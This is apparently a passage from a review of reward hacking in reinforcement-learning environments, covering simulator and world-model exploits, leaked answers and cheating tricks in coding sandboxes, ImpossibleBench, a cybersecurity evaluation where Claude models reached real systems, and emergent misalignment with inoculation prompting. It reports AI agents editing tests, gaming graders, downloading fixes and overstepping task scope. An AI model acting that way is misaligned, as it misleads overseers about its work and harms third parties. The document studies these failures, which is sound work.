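Two programs can each work properly and still have a flaw in the connection between them. Researchers usually connect a commercial game to a learning algorithm through a wrapper, software that passes observations and rewards to the agent and its actions back to the game. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft benchmark in which other agents let enemy shields recharge, described such a flaw to Dharna and colleagues.

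In the first experiments without rewards for partial progress, the agents' rewards went up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. Recordings showed that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the wrapper controlled their units. Once they left that area, the program that normally plays StarCraft against people took over, and it fought quite well.

Agents could leave the area covered by the wrapper and let the game's own program, a better player, finish the battle. Nobody had listed this option among their actions. It came from combining three reasonable design choices: the game has a program ready to control units, the wrapper covers a limited area, and the reward is for victory, which avoids the problem with shields. Leaving the area is also much easier to learn than coordinating a team in combat.

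When agents farmed shields, their falling win rate revealed the problem. Here the win rate presumably rose with the reward, because the team was actually winning, so someone had to watch the battles to find the exploit. The designers then changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer step in. A penalty for triggering it might also have worked, but the exploit would still have been possible. Foerster's account is good evidence that the exploit occurred, but it gives no win rates or training times, so it doesn't show how easily agents find it.

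### Simulators learned from recordings

Some simulators use a world model instead of hand-written rules. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what an agent will observe after each action. Training an agent inside the model often takes fewer resources than training it in the real environment, and is useful when the physics is hard to write down.

Even a model that is nearly always right can be bad for training, because training can lead the robot to the places where the model is wrong. The corridor has 21 cells where the robot can choose between two actions, so a model has to predict 42 outcomes. Suppose it gets 41 of them right but predicts that stepping back from cell −1 leads to the dock, when it actually leads to the pit. With a reward of 10 for docking, zero elsewhere and γ = 0.99, walking to the real dock is worth about 8.3, while stepping back twice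 appears to be worth 9.9. A robot that follows the best policy in the model will therefore walk into the pit.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran into this problem in *World Models* with a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player earns a reward of 1 for each step survived, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a model to predict the next compressed screen and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

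In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some episodes. It could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form by moving in certain ways. These movements don't work in the real game. The model had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be wrong in situations that random play rarely reaches, and the controller had an incentive to reach those situations.

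The choice of observations made this easier, because the controller received the model's entire hidden state, the numbers the network uses to represent the past. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal memory of the game engine. The controller could therefore learn which movements changed the hidden state so that the model generated no fireballs. Withholding the hidden state would lower performance, though. In a separate car-racing task, controllers scored 906 with it and 632 without it.

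Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. At each step, it gives probabilities for several possible futures, and a setting called the temperature determines how often the less likely ones occur. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
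| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play, for comparison | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, controllers had nearly perfect scores in the model and did slightly worse than random play in the game. At 0.10, the model almost never switched to a future in which a monster fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller didn't really have to find a flaw to score well, and it couldn't learn to dodge. At higher temperatures, the monsters fired again and the model's mistakes were harder to exploit. At 1.30, the model was so erratic that the average score in the game fell again, although results varied much less from one episode to the next.

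The score in the model doesn't help in choosing the temperature, because the most exploitable models gave the highest scores. Ha and Schmidhuber could compare temperatures because they had the real game to test in. A designer who builds a world model because real trials are expensive will be able to run fewer of these tests.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how far a better model could solve the problem. It adapts the definition of a hackable proxy by keeping the reward fixed and comparing two sets of rules for what happens next, the model's and reality's. A model is exploitable if some policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. The paper proves that, if policies may change their behaviour over time, every model is exploitable unless all policies rank exactly the same in the model as in reality, or all policies do equally well in one of the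 two.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps less with imperfect models than with imperfect rewards. Under mild conditions, for any such list there is an imperfect reward that never reverses the ranking of two policies, but the paper gives no matching guarantee for models. As with hackable rewards, training may never reach the pair of policies whose ranking is reversed. The paper also defines a weaker standard, which an imperfect model can meet if the agent doesn't plan too far ahead.

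Roboticists now use these exploits to find errors. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot inside a world model to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. People first explored the model with a virtual-reality headset to look for places where it behaved wrongly. The team also trained policies that earned artificially high returns from errors in the model or in its learned reward. They ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the model further on the recordings.

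They did this seven times for the humanoid, and the exploiting policies supplied 4.4 of its 20.9 hours of training data. The final policies, trained from scratch in the model, worked on real robots without further training. The seven rounds suggest that fixing one error often left others to find. The method also requires deliberately running a flawed policy on real hardware, which may be acceptable with a box on a table but not with a fusion reactor. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead penalizes stretches of simulated experience in which the model's predictions are badly wrong, so that those stretches influence the policy less.

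### A circuit that picked up the radio

Real hardware avoids simulator errors, but it also lets anything else in the room affect the result. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied the connections between ten transistors and favoured the circuits that scored well. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but Layzell left capacitors out to see whether the algorithm could find another way.

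Transistors are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance, so the algorithm at first had no partial successes to improve. Layzell added a progress reward for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. In 10 of 20 runs, the algorithm produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency unstable. They seemed to be amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The score covered only two milliseconds of output, during which the radio signal was steady enough to pass. A longer measurement or a test in a room without computers might have exposed these circuits.

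Other circuits depended on the laboratory in less obvious ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because they used it as a path for current. Some successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The experimenters' description of the circuit left out this equipment, but it affected the output and therefore the score, so it was part of the environment.

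Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because the simulation's designers would have had to model radio waves from nearby computers in advance. But leaving out such details can also rule out good solutions. When Bird and Layzell simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, the simulated circuits didn't oscillate.

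## Tests, files and feedback in language-model environments

Environments for language models contain many things that nobody listed. The agent works on a computer with thousands of files, many installed programs and often an internet connection, and any of these may contain the answer to its task.

### A computer, a written task and a grader

For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers what language-model environments look like. The agent gets a written task and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a grader scores the result. The agent might have to fix a bug in a software project, which the grader checks by running tests. Or it might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on an imitation holiday-rental website. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that exists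 for one episode.

Developers build many coding tasks from public projects on the website GitHub. These projects use a program called git, which stores every saved change (a commit), so anyone with the full history can restore the code as it was on any date. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, describes how its software turns a past change into a task:

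1. Take a change that fixed a reported problem, and separate the fix from the tests that came with it.
2. Restore the project to its state before the fix.
3. Check that the tests fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one.

The agent gets the code from before a bug was fixed and a description of the problem, and the original fix serves as the reference solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that passing the tests only approximates the real objective, which is a correct fix.

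Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, write this set-up as a problem statement, a repository and a verifier V, their name for the grader. If s is the state of the repository when the agent stops, the reward is

r = V(s), which is either 0 or 1

The grader checks only the final state, so the agent earns the same reward for copying a fix as for working out an identical one itself.

The training software has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the results:

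advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose an agent tries a hard task 16 times and passes once, by finding the original fix. That attempt has an advantage of about 3.9, and each of the others has about −0.26. If every attempt had failed, all the advantages would be zero and the agent would have learned nothing from the task. An exploit can therefore have the most influence on tasks the agent can't otherwise solve.

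### What the agent can look at

The designer of the corridor decided exactly what the robot observed, which was one number per step. A language-model agent chooses many of its own observations by opening files, running commands and requesting web pages. The designer controls only what the agent can access, and may determine much of that by accident. For example, copying a whole project into the sandbox can also copy its version history.

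*Maco-RL* (2026) reports finding reference solutions in git history, leftover build files, installed copies of the project and parallel source folders. In one task, the agent copied missing code from a build folder to where it belonged. Such copies are ordinary in software projects, so a programmer preparing the task might not think of them as answers.

Replies to the agent's commands can also give it more information than the designer intended. In OpenReward, a software package for serving environments, each tool returns text or images, an optional reward, a flag for whether the episode is over, and optional metadata. If the connecting software copies the whole reply into the model's input, the agent also reads the metadata, which the designer may have meant only for bookkeeping. The agent sees error messages too, because it needs them to correct failed commands.

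Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations".

### An audit of 147 environments

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a language model to work in groups. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight other copies as specialists. The agents share files and a message board. The training software gives them all the same advantage, so if one specialist finds a leaked answer, training reinforces what the whole group did.

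Training used 147 environments, most of them built in-house and the rest public. Zarov and colleagues checked them before training, but they found many of the faults only when agents began to exploit them. They kept auditing throughout the run, with a new round every one to three days. A round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions (a session is one episode in one environment) and applied four kinds of check:

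- **Rules for every session:** each session should have only one final result, accept nothing after it and contain no infinite or undefined rewards.
- **Health:** the auditors measured how many sessions crashed.
- **Suspicious patterns:** they searched commands and outputs for signs such as reading the grader's files or downloading from a code-hosting site.
- **Scores:** many sessions with exactly the same score suggested that a constant answer was earning it. The auditors also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it really did.

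They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. By the end they had made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

| Fault | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reach the agent in feedback | Hidden test names in a failure message | 60 |
| The agent can recover the solution | The original fix in git history | 14 |
| The program passes its work to an existing one | A "Rust" server that starts a Python server | 15 |
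| The program stores the expected answers | A table of outputs for known test programs | 2 |
| A trivial answer scores well | Reporting an error for every input | 16 |
| The reward formula favours the wrong behaviour | More reward for more tool calls | 11 |
| An answer that can't be graded ends the episode | Unusable input | 24 |
| The environment grades repeat submissions again | A second final result | 48 |
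| Technical failures end sessions | Running out of memory | 49 |
| A model used as grader fails | A reply without a verdict | 11 |
| Wrong grades or broken tasks | Swapped arguments in the grading code | 34 |
| Agents interfere with each other | Two agents using one counter at once | 24 |
| The environment blocks honest work or hides results | A check that rejects a legitimate program | 23 |
| Faulty task lists | Empty prompts | 3 |

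These are one developer's figures for its own environments. The right-hand column counts environments with at least one fix, so a leak that affected a single session counts as much as one that affected thousands. An environment can also appear in several rows. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a second model on the unrepaired environments, so nobody knows how much worse the model would have been without the fixes. The searches could have missed exploits that matched none of the patterns and didn't produce unusual scores.

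Public environments had many of the same problems, and Zarov and colleagues had trouble with nearly all the ones they used. Some lacked instructions or reference programs, so agents could fail because the task was broken.

### Answers in feedback, files and memory

The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was that feedback, metadata or error messages gave the agent some form of the reference answer. SWE-rebench V2, a public set of coding tasks, responded to each failed submission with the name and result of every hidden test. Programmers often name a test after the behaviour it checks, so a list of names can reveal part of what a correct answer must do. The repaired environments report only whether the submission was correct, its score and some counts.

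The second kind of leak was in the files. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two more public sets, copied each project's full history into the sandbox, including the later commit with the fix. SWE-smith, which creates tasks by inserting bugs, left each bug as an uncommitted change. Git can show and undo such changes, so the agent could restore the working code with a single command.

Of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, 519 still had the finished code on another branch of the repository. Yet *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the task developer's report, describes removing all later commits and the references to them. The released tasks may have differed from those the developer used in its own training, or the cleaning may have missed some. Either way, it was worth checking the sandboxes instead of relying on the description.

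*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same leak in the official sandboxes for SWE-bench, a standard benchmark that many developers use to compare coding agents. In an experiment with an older Qwen model trained in sandboxes that still had the leak, the report counted certain commands as attempts to exploit git history. This count doesn't show whether the attempts succeeded, and it may include legitimate commands, because a programmer can have good reasons to read a project's history.

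Du and colleagues measured similar behaviour before adding protections. Agents read the git history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. They also edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases.

A model may already know some of the answers. In one of General Reasoning's environments, agents bet on historical cricket matches and won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by the market odds. Zarov and colleagues say this is consistent with the model remembering results from its original training data. It could also reflect some skill at betting. Changing the sandbox can't remove such knowledge, but a designer can sometimes make it less useful. In an environment about insuring against catastrophes, Zarov and colleagues altered the historical storms slightly so that the agent couldn't recognise the season.

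### High scores without the intended program

In several of General Reasoning's environments, agents had to build a system from scratch in a given programming language, and the grader ran the finished program on hidden tests. One task was to write a version of the database Redis in Rust. An agent submitted a small Rust program that started a database server written in Python. The server answered the test requests, so the agent earned reward without writing the difficult part in Rust.

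The grader was supposed to run the program in a restricted space where the program couldn't start Python. The restriction didn't work on this platform, and the grader ran the program without it and gave no warning. The designers had also left a copy of Python in the sandbox. In other environments, a C compiler ran an existing compiler, and a Markdown parser contained a renamed copy of an existing library.

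Repairing the restricted space would have stopped the Rust program from starting another program, but an agent could still have built existing code into its submission. Zarov and colleagues therefore check the source code and the build process before the program runs. For Rust, they forbid language features that could bypass the other checks, reject programs that can start other programs, and allow only approved libraries.

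An agent can also submit a program that contains the answers. In the C compiler environment, agents could see the practice programs, and the sandbox included the established compiler gcc because other tools needed it. An agent could run gcc on every practice program and store the results in a table. The designers anticipated this and graded submissions on altered copies of the programs, but they changed only names and spacing. One agent wrote a lookup that ignored both, and its table matched all 518 altered copies. Its submission scored 1,247 points, compared with 289 for the best honest submission.

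When the designers rewrote the programs more thoroughly, for example by adding redundant parentheses, the table failed on 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues think the complete fix is to generate new programs for each build, because an agent can't store an answer to a program that doesn't exist yet.

Sixteen environments gave substantial scores to trivial answers. In one, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Printing "error" for every program earned 28.74 points, three quarters of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly 28.74. In a graphics environment, the expected result was failure in 93% of the visible tests of one function. A driver in which that function always failed accounted for about 80% of each of the three best scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

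Testing an interpreter on many invalid inputs is reasonable, since a good interpreter has to reject them. Counting every correct rejection equally is a mistake when most of the tests are invalid inputs, because a program that rejects everything then gets most of the points.

A more careful formula can have the same weakness. For a task about checking cryptographic data, the designers multiplied the share of valid examples that a program accepted by the share of invalid examples that it rejected. A constant answer gets one of these completely wrong, so it scores zero. A coin flip gets about half of each right:

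½ × ½ = ¼

In a simulation, that quarter gave a program that guessed at random a score of about 12,200, or eight times that of a partial but genuine solution. Scoring rules can correct for chance (see the section on checks before training).

### Faulty endings and false zeros

The flag that ends an episode also caused problems. In 24 environments, submitting something the grader couldn't score ended the session, so an agent that made a formatting mistake lost the chance to correct it and earn any remaining reward. The repaired environments let the agent continue.

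Other environments graded work again when an agent resubmitted it. Zarov and colleagues add up all the rewards in a session, so an agent could collect rewards twice for the same work. This is like a charging dock that gives the corridor robot another 10 points whenever it steps back on. Their software now prevents double rewards. The 48 environments in the table are those that adopted the new version, but agents had not necessarily exploited the fault in all of them.

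When a session crashes, the training software can discard it or try again. Reporting the crash as a score of zero does more damage, because the agent is then trained as if its work had failed. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts are correct, so each correct attempt should have an advantage of 1. If one of them crashes during grading and receives a zero, its advantage becomes about −0.88, and training discourages a correct attempt.

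Zarov and colleagues found that false zeros correlate with what the agent does, whereas random ones would mostly add noise. For example, an agent that tests its work thoroughly might use more memory, crash more often and so receive more false zeros. Training would then favour less testing, even though nobody had written a penalty for testing.

Du and colleagues give crashed sessions no weight in training, and they report failed set-ups as failures instead of as scores of zero. They still train on valid attempts that the agent didn't finish, because failing to finish can be the agent's fault. They also found the opposite error, in which the grader applied the reference fix before testing, so an agent could pass without doing anything. If every attempt at a task passes for this reason, all the advantages are zero, so the main harm is wasted computing time.

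If crashed sessions are discarded, an agent with poor work to submit could avoid a low score by breaking the grader. Zarov and colleagues rejected a safety measure that would have blocked grading whenever the restricted space failed to start, because an agent could have disabled that space deliberately. They decided to record the failure and grade the program anyway.

### Closing one route and finding another

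After Zarov and colleagues removed later commits from the OpenSWE tasks, agents started downloading the solution. In one audit, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, and earned almost nine tenths of the sample's total reward. In SWE-rebench V2, downloads produced 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

Zarov and colleagues call this displacement, meaning that closing one route to an exploit leads agents to use another. The audit shows that agents could still get the answer after the git history was removed. It can't show how much of the behaviour moved from one route to the other, because Zarov and colleagues don't say how many of the sessions had used the history before the cleaning.

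*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) notes that researchers already knew about leaks through git history, but many new exploits appeared late in training. Agents reconnected their local copy of a project to GitHub or used other programs to download its history. The Qwen team added a rule that blocked this behaviour. *One to More, More to One* (2026) found both methods in trial runs without restrictions.

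According to *The Verification Horizon*, cleaning the history and cutting off the network where possible wasn't enough, because better agents found shortcuts that designers struggled to anticipate. In the cleaned environments, agents still searched the project history in about 21% of attempts. These attempts passed slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%), so searching the history no longer seemed to help much. But the 4.3% of attempts in which agents retrieved part of a solution passed 72.3% of the time. The difference could partly reflect which tasks those agents were attempting, and the overall correlation between this behaviour and success was weak.

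The Qwen team then added a monitor that scans each rollout for known shortcuts and lowers the reward for using them. After each stage of training, another model reviews some of the rollouts and looks for new shortcuts to add. The results on three sets of coding tasks were:

| Average share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
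| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The second row suggests that the agent became better at solving the tasks and didn't just stop using shortcuts. However, the same monitor guided the training and measured the result, so any shortcut it failed to recognise would count as a legitimate success.

### Fixing the property

Zarov and colleagues draw the rule "Close the property, not the symptom" from these cases. Changing the names in a test program deals with only one kind of lookup table. New test programs directly check the desired property, which is that a program can handle code it hasn't seen. In a coding task, deleting one commit removes one copy of the fix, but the designer wants to keep every copy out of the agent's reach.

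Network access makes it difficult to keep agents from finding an existing fix for their task. Blocking the network completely is simple, but agents may need it to install software or download data. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes hiding the git folder and allowing connections only to approved services. Agents can still get the fix if an approved service also distributes the project in the task. For projects written in Go, the public package service can provide any later version of the code, including one with the fix.

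Zarov and colleagues therefore set network rules for each task as well as for each service. An agent can download ordinary Go packages, but not the project it must repair or other people's copies of it. The rules can be looser while the environment installs its software, but they tighten before the agent runs its first command.

The agents have administrator rights in the sandbox, so they can change almost any file there, including the tools that check their work. Zarov and colleagues keep the reference answers and network controls on other computers, and put hidden tests in the sandbox only for grading. An outside server also compares important files with a record from the start of the session. Agents in 25 environments still interfered with the platform itself, for example by stopping the program that ran their commands. Each of these actions ended the agent's session, and the auditors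 found no case in which an agent obtained login credentials.

Some checks still run inside the sandbox, so an agent could hide its changes from them by replacing several of the checking tools in a coordinated way. Zarov and colleagues haven't seen this happen, and they could search for it in the command logs, which they store outside the sandbox.

Stricter environments can also make honest work harder. *One to More, More to One* keeps the version labels from before the task because some projects need them to build correctly. Du and colleagues hide the git history while the agent works and restore it for grading. At General Reasoning, 23 environments needed fixes because they blocked legitimate programs or hid results from the agent. Zarov and colleagues now test new restrictions on rollouts and make sure a block can be lifted if a later check finds nothing wrong.

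## Instructions that do not match the environment

A language model's instructions are part of what it observes, so a false or incomplete description of the environment is a design choice, even if unintentional. It can change the agent's behaviour even when the tools, files and grader all work as the designer intended. The corridor robot, by contrast, never read the designer's notes, so swapping the words "dock" and "pit" in them made no difference to its behaviour.

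### Tests that ask for more than the task does

The tests in a coding task usually come from the original fix. The programmer wrote them to check that change, so they may depend on details missing from the task description.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such tasks. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three to a problem, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

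The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, a task from the code-checking project pylint was to improve diagrams, but its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`. That name was not in the description, so a correct solution that called the function something else failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but the original change had fixed three, and the tests covered all three.

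OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model found hard, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and the audit did not cover the remaining 362.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and 200 were found to be broken. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

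That figure combines faults with opposite effects. Some tests reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the model must have passed some of the broken ones. The benchmark's maintainers have since done a much larger clean-up. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that they spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks for the second version.

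Both audits concern benchmarks, where a bad test produces a misleading score. Developers build training tasks in much the same way, but a bad test in a training task also changes what the agent learns. Suppose an agent attempts a task 16 times. Twelve attempts fix the bug exactly as described but fail an overly strict test, and the other four pass. By the formula in the previous section, each of the twelve correct fixes has an advantage of about −0.58, and each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.73. Training therefore discourages the agent from following the description and encourages whatever the four passing attempts did, which could be guessing a function name or writing code that recognises the test.

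A model that meets a requirement not stated in its instructions could also be remembering the original fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

An impossible test may do little harm early in training, because the agent learns nothing from a task it always fails. It may do more harm later, once the agent is good enough to find another way to pass.

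### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created this kind of mismatch to see what models would do. They used a language model to alter the tests of existing coding tasks in one of two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, so a function that should return 4 must return 5 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. They made 103 tasks of each type from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 of each from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that neither the reference solution nor an empty change could pass.

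The instructions gave the description priority over the tests and prohibited the model from modifying the tests. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, so the ideal score is zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite instructions not to. OpenAI's models also used methods that left the tests unchanged. In one task, a test required the same value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that compared as equal to any string. Other programs counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second call.

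Small changes to the instructions sometimes had large effects:

| Change to the instructions | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording | Conflicting puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter wording | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording | Conflicting SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
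| An option to stop and ask for a person | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest wording told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two disagree. A model that passes the tests under that wording has obeyed half of its instructions, so calling this cheating seems a little harsh. The strictest wording resolved the conflict by telling the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, which gave it something acceptable to do. The option to stop probably worked for a similar reason, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

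Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing them, but didn't prevent the other ways of cheating. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

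These results show how finished models from 2025 behave, not what models learn from training on impossible tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B on 103 such puzzles and gave it hints about two exploits, one of which was ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, it did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training, which took only 24 steps.

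### A simulation with a live internet connection

Instructions can also be wrong about the boundaries of a task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. The prompt stated that everything was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. It did not limit where Claude could look.

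The machines did have internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, and says that neither company knew about the problem until July 2026. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

The false statement made the evidence harder to interpret. Designers of such tests often include realistic details, so a model that believes it is in a simulation can take a real company's computer for a convincing imitation. The three models involved reacted differently as signs accumulated that their targets were real:

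- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered. Its actions affected 15 real systems.
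- An unreleased research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that one was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope. This is a company's account of its own mistake, and nobody has rerun the tests with a corrected prompt. The false description also can't fully explain the models' behaviour, since Opus 4.7 continued after working out that the description was false. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed.

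Designers can test a claim like "you have no internet access" before the run starts. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The prompt also had no instructions for what Claude should do if the claim was false. An option to stop and report might have helped, as a similar option did for GPT-5 on impossible tasks, but Anthropic didn't test this.

### Permission to exploit the grader

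Telling a model not to cheat can work after training, as the impossible puzzles show. But during training, the reward can outweigh the instruction. If the grader rewards an exploit that the prompt forbids, the agent practices breaking rules as well as using the exploit.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examined what else an agent learns in this situation. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the set-up in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. MacDiarmid's team told a model about certain exploits, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where those exploits worked.

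In unrelated tests, models that had learned to exploit the graders also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' values. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour more broadly. In one test, a model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The test measures whether the model invents a violation.

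MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the training prompt to say that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The models still exploited it, but the broader misbehaviour mostly didn't appear. Jose and Stastny write that this technique, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies tested.

The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from how the model interprets its own behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) suggests that if the training prompt asks for a behaviour, the model doesn't learn to produce it unasked. A related explanation is that models learn from human writing that people who cheat often do other bad things. When an agent cheats against instructions, training strengthens whatever in the network led it to disobey, and some of that may carry over to other situations. If the instructions permit cheating, a cooperative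 agent can earn the same reward without disobeying.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern in their experiment with impossible puzzles. They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. Llama models that had learned to exploit the tests scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. Models that had learned the exploits, but whose training included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", scored about as low as models that had never learned them.

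Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission before the reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model seemed to accept this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned the exploits, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no permission. They think the documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment that they were meant to break. A designer who asks a model whether it has understood the rules may therefore learn little about how further training will change it.

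Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had more mixed results with four open models. Their prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them anyway. Misalignment was inconsistent. Even in the four worst runs with this prompt, average misalignment scores were between 4.0% and 6.4%, although the rate of framing a colleague reached 27%. They also compared six wordings on one small model. It learned to exploit the grader under all of them, fastest when the prompt asked for exploits, and the prompts meant to inoculate it produced the most misalignment on two tests. Each wording had only one run, so this is weak evidence against the method, but the benefit isn't guaranteed.

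A more basic objection is that some prompts may still bring out the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code under a prompt that described the model as malicious and evil. The models behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and "You write secure code" also did to some extent.

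*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same with three sets of bad examples. Prompts that resembled the training prompt could trigger misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but didn't disappear when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning. These results show that a model can pass standard tests and still misbehave, so a designer should also test with prompts that look like the ones used in training. The experiments all used training on fixed examples, so they don't show how large the problem is after reinforcement learning.

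Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to remove the trigger by replacing the English prompt with an invented word that exists only as numbers inside the model. They deleted the word after training so that users couldn't type it. In their main comparisons, typing the English prompt then made at most 8% of answers misaligned, compared with 12% to 32% after an ordinary form of inoculation. The method failed for flattery and harassment. In two of the three models, an attacker with access to the model's internal numbers could recover much of the bad behaviour, which fits their conclusion that the method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

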